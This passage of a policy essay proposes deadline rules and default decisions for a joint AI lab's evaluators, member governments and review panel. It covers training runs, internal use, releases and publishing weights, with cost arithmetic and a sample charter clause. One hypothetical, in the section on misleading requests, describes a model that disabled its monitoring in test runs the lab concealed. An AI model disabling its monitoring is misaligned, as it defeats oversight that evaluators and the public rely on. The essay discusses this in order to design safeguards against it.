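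Finally, delay can be dangerous if it helps a less careful rival. Suppose a 30-day wait raised the chance of a separate $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. That would add $10 million to the $30 million cost of waiting, and the limit would rise only from 0.3% to 0.4%. The effect could be much larger in a close race, but a lab that wants approval can always point to a rival, so evaluators should ask for evidence that the rival is close and less careful.

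### Applying this to AI decisions

The table suggests a default for each decision, using "may" in the "may proceed" sense.

| Decision | What the lab could still undo | If nobody has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Modest training run | Nearly everything, by stopping the run and deleting the model | The lab may begin |
| Much larger training run | The run itself, but not a theft or damage the model has already done | The lab may train up to the first checkpoint if the evaluators' report is favourable |
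| Internal use | Access to the model, but not the effects of its work | The lab may use the model only for safety tests |
| Limited release | Access for a few known customers | The lab may proceed if the report is favourable |
| General release | The service, but not misuse that has already happened | The lab waits |
| Publishing the weights | Almost nothing | The lab waits |

A modest training run repeats a method that evaluators have already examined, with slightly more computation. The resulting model is unlikely to surprise anyone, and the lab can stop the run early.

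A much larger run is harder to judge, partly because delay is expensive. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost $144 million at the same assumed price. If the run could cause $10 billion of harm, the limit would be about 1.4%. Evaluators would struggle to show that a model well beyond anything they had tested posed less risk than that. The lab could also use the chips for other work while it waited, which would lower the limit. Training up to the first checkpoint is a compromise, because it keeps the chips in use while the model is still relatively weak.

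Internal use can be hard to reverse. The lab can cut off access at any time, but by then the model may have written code that the lab depends on or helped to train its successor. Safety tests should continue during the delay because they produce information that the evaluators lack.

A limited release exposes the model to fewer people, and the lab knows who they are. With a general release, a jailbreak can spread to a huge number of users before the lab withdraws the service. Waiting has serious drawbacks for both kinds of release, but the irreversible harm is probably much larger for a general release.

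Publishing the weights is the easiest case because nobody can reverse it and a delay costs little, since the lab can keep selling access to the model in the meantime. If each day of delay costs $100,000, a 30-day wait costs $3 million. For a possible harm of $10 billion, the break-even probability of harm is 0.03%.

### A sample clause for a joint lab

A charter could combine these defaults with the better parts of the existing systems:

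1. The lab's evaluators have 5 days to check a request against a published list. If they don't name anything missing, the request counts as complete.
2. They then have 30 days to report. They can extend this once, by up to 15 days, to finish a test that they name.
3. Member governments have 10 days after the report is due to object in writing. They must give reasons related to safety or security, which all the other members can read. A government that sends nothing counts as having no objection.
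4. If the report is favourable and nobody objects, the request succeeds. Otherwise it goes automatically to a standing panel of three people, who have 10 days to decide by majority. A request to publish weights always goes to the panel.
5. If the panel doesn't decide in time, the defaults in the table apply.
6. The evaluators or the panel can later suspend any activity if they find new evidence of serious danger. A suspension by the evaluators ends after 21 days unless the panel confirms it.

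An uncontested request would take at most 60 days and a contested one at most 70. Seventy days is almost as long as the gap between the releases of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a lab would have to file while still preparing a training run or testing checkpoints of a model it wanted to release.

Governments would find the panel the hardest part to accept. It settles the matter when heads of government disagree, but only by giving three people a power that the member governments would rather keep. The governments could choose the three together for fixed terms and bar them from taking instructions.

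The power to suspend needs limits too, or a government could use it to regain a veto. One model is Rep. Scott Peters' *CERTAIN Act*, a US proposal to protect permits that agencies have already granted. One of its grounds for suspending a permit is "specific, immediate, substantial, and proximate harm" that the agency had not considered or could not have anticipated. For AI, "immediate" is too strict. If someone stole a model's weights today, the first attack using them might come months later, when suspending the run would no longer help.

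### An overloaded evaluator

Suppose the evaluators can finish only half of the requests they receive. Under the clause, late requests go to the panel, but the panel has no test results and can't produce them in 10 days. It would probably refuse the requests or fail to decide. Modest training runs would then go ahead, while general releases would wait. That is tolerable for a few weeks, but a lab would be in trouble if it lasted a year.

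The default for modest runs also has a loophole. Suppose a run counts as modest if it uses up to 1.5 times as much computation as the previous one. After five unexamined runs, the lab could be using more than seven times as much computation as in the last run evaluators examined. The clause should therefore compare each run with the last one evaluators examined.

A deadline rule cannot replace staff, however it is worded. Before the new US permitting law passed, the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued that Congress had to provide enough money to rebuild the agencies' capacity. Money alone may not be enough. According to the GAO, funding for BIS roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but the bureau had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. A joint lab's charter could use the backlog arithmetic to tie the evaluators' budget to the number of requests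 the lab expects to make, and let them hire approved outside evaluators whenever too many reviews run late.

### A hostile member government

A training run should stop if a government has good reasons to stop it, but under this clause the government can't stop it by staying silent. It has to send reasons that the other members can check, and then two of the three panel members have to agree with it.

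The government has other ways to cause delay. It could send the evaluators hundreds of questions, but the clause makes this less useful because only the evaluators can extend the review, and only once. The government could also pressure a panel member to stay away, so the two remaining members should be able to make a decision if they both agree. Finally, it could claim that every run is much larger than the last, so the charter should define a modest run in numbers.

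Delaying a general release would be easier. The release waits by default, so the government would only need to keep the panel from deciding. If one panel member is absent and the other two disagree, the release could wait indefinitely. The charter could reduce this risk by naming a substitute for each panel member and sending the request back to a full panel after another 10 days.

The clause can't do much about power that a government holds outside the lab. The country that hosts the data centre could cut off its electricity or use its export-control law. It could also tell the lab's managers not to file a request, so the review period would never begin. The managers would need the right to file without any government's consent, and some protection from dismissal if they used it.

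### An incomplete or misleading request

If the lab forgets to include its security plan, the evaluators can say so within five days, and the review starts when the plan arrives. If they notice a gap later, such as on day 20, the clause should stop the clock until the lab answers. Otherwise, a lab could hold back an awkward test result and let the time run out. The clock should stop only if the missing material was on the published list or the evaluators explain how it could change their conclusion.

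The completeness check can't detect a false document. Suppose the lab reports that its model passed every safety test but leaves out ten runs in which the model disabled its monitoring. The evaluators might not notice, and the lab could begin training. Once the evaluators found out, they could suspend the run. The lab would lose some computation, and the public would probably be safe unless the model had already caused damage. If the lab had published the weights, suspension would be useless, which is another reason a request to publish should always need the panel's approval.

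The penalty for deception has to outweigh what the lab could gain from it. A lab that knowingly misled its evaluators could lose deemed approval for the next year, so that even a modest training run would need explicit approval. Honest mistakes shouldn't trigger the penalty, because a hostile government would then search each file for small errors and call them deception.

### The case for a single rule

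The clause is complicated, and people could dispute each of its boundaries. A charter could instead treat silence as approval, or as denial, for every request.

Supporters of approving every request by default when the deadline passes can point out that any government would still be free to object. Writing a one-page refusal takes an afternoon, so governments would lose only the ability to block a request without admitting it. If ten governments have each had a month to study a request and none has found a reason to object, the chance that it is dangerous may be very small. With a single rule, a hostile member also couldn't dispute which category a request belongs in.

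That argument depends on someone having reviewed the release. If the evaluators are overloaded and the governments are waiting for their report, silence from ten governments is no more reassuring than silence from one. For a release that could cause $10 billion of harm, the members would need to be confident that the risk was below about 0.3%, which they can't be if nobody has read the files.

The best argument for refusing every application by default when the deadline passes is that a delay usually costs money, while a dangerous release may kill people. A lab could misuse any exception, for instance by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. A default refusal also needn't last long if a panel can settle the matter in 10 days. In the model, such a short delay is worth accepting unless the risk or the harm is very small. Refusal is already the default under the FDA's rule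 for selling new medicines.

The panel is the weak point of this approach. American export law has an elaborate series of appeals that ends with the president, yet companies still report waits of more than a year. If the panel stopped working, a rule that treats every missed deadline as a denial would let any government block training runs by not responding, including small runs that pose little danger.

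If the members could agree on only one rule for missed deadlines, the right choice would depend on what the lab was allowed to do. If the lab could publish its weights, every missed deadline would need to count as a refusal, because a single mistake could be permanent. If the lab only trained modest models and kept them on its own computers, it would be reasonable to treat every missed deadline as an approval once the evaluators had reported.
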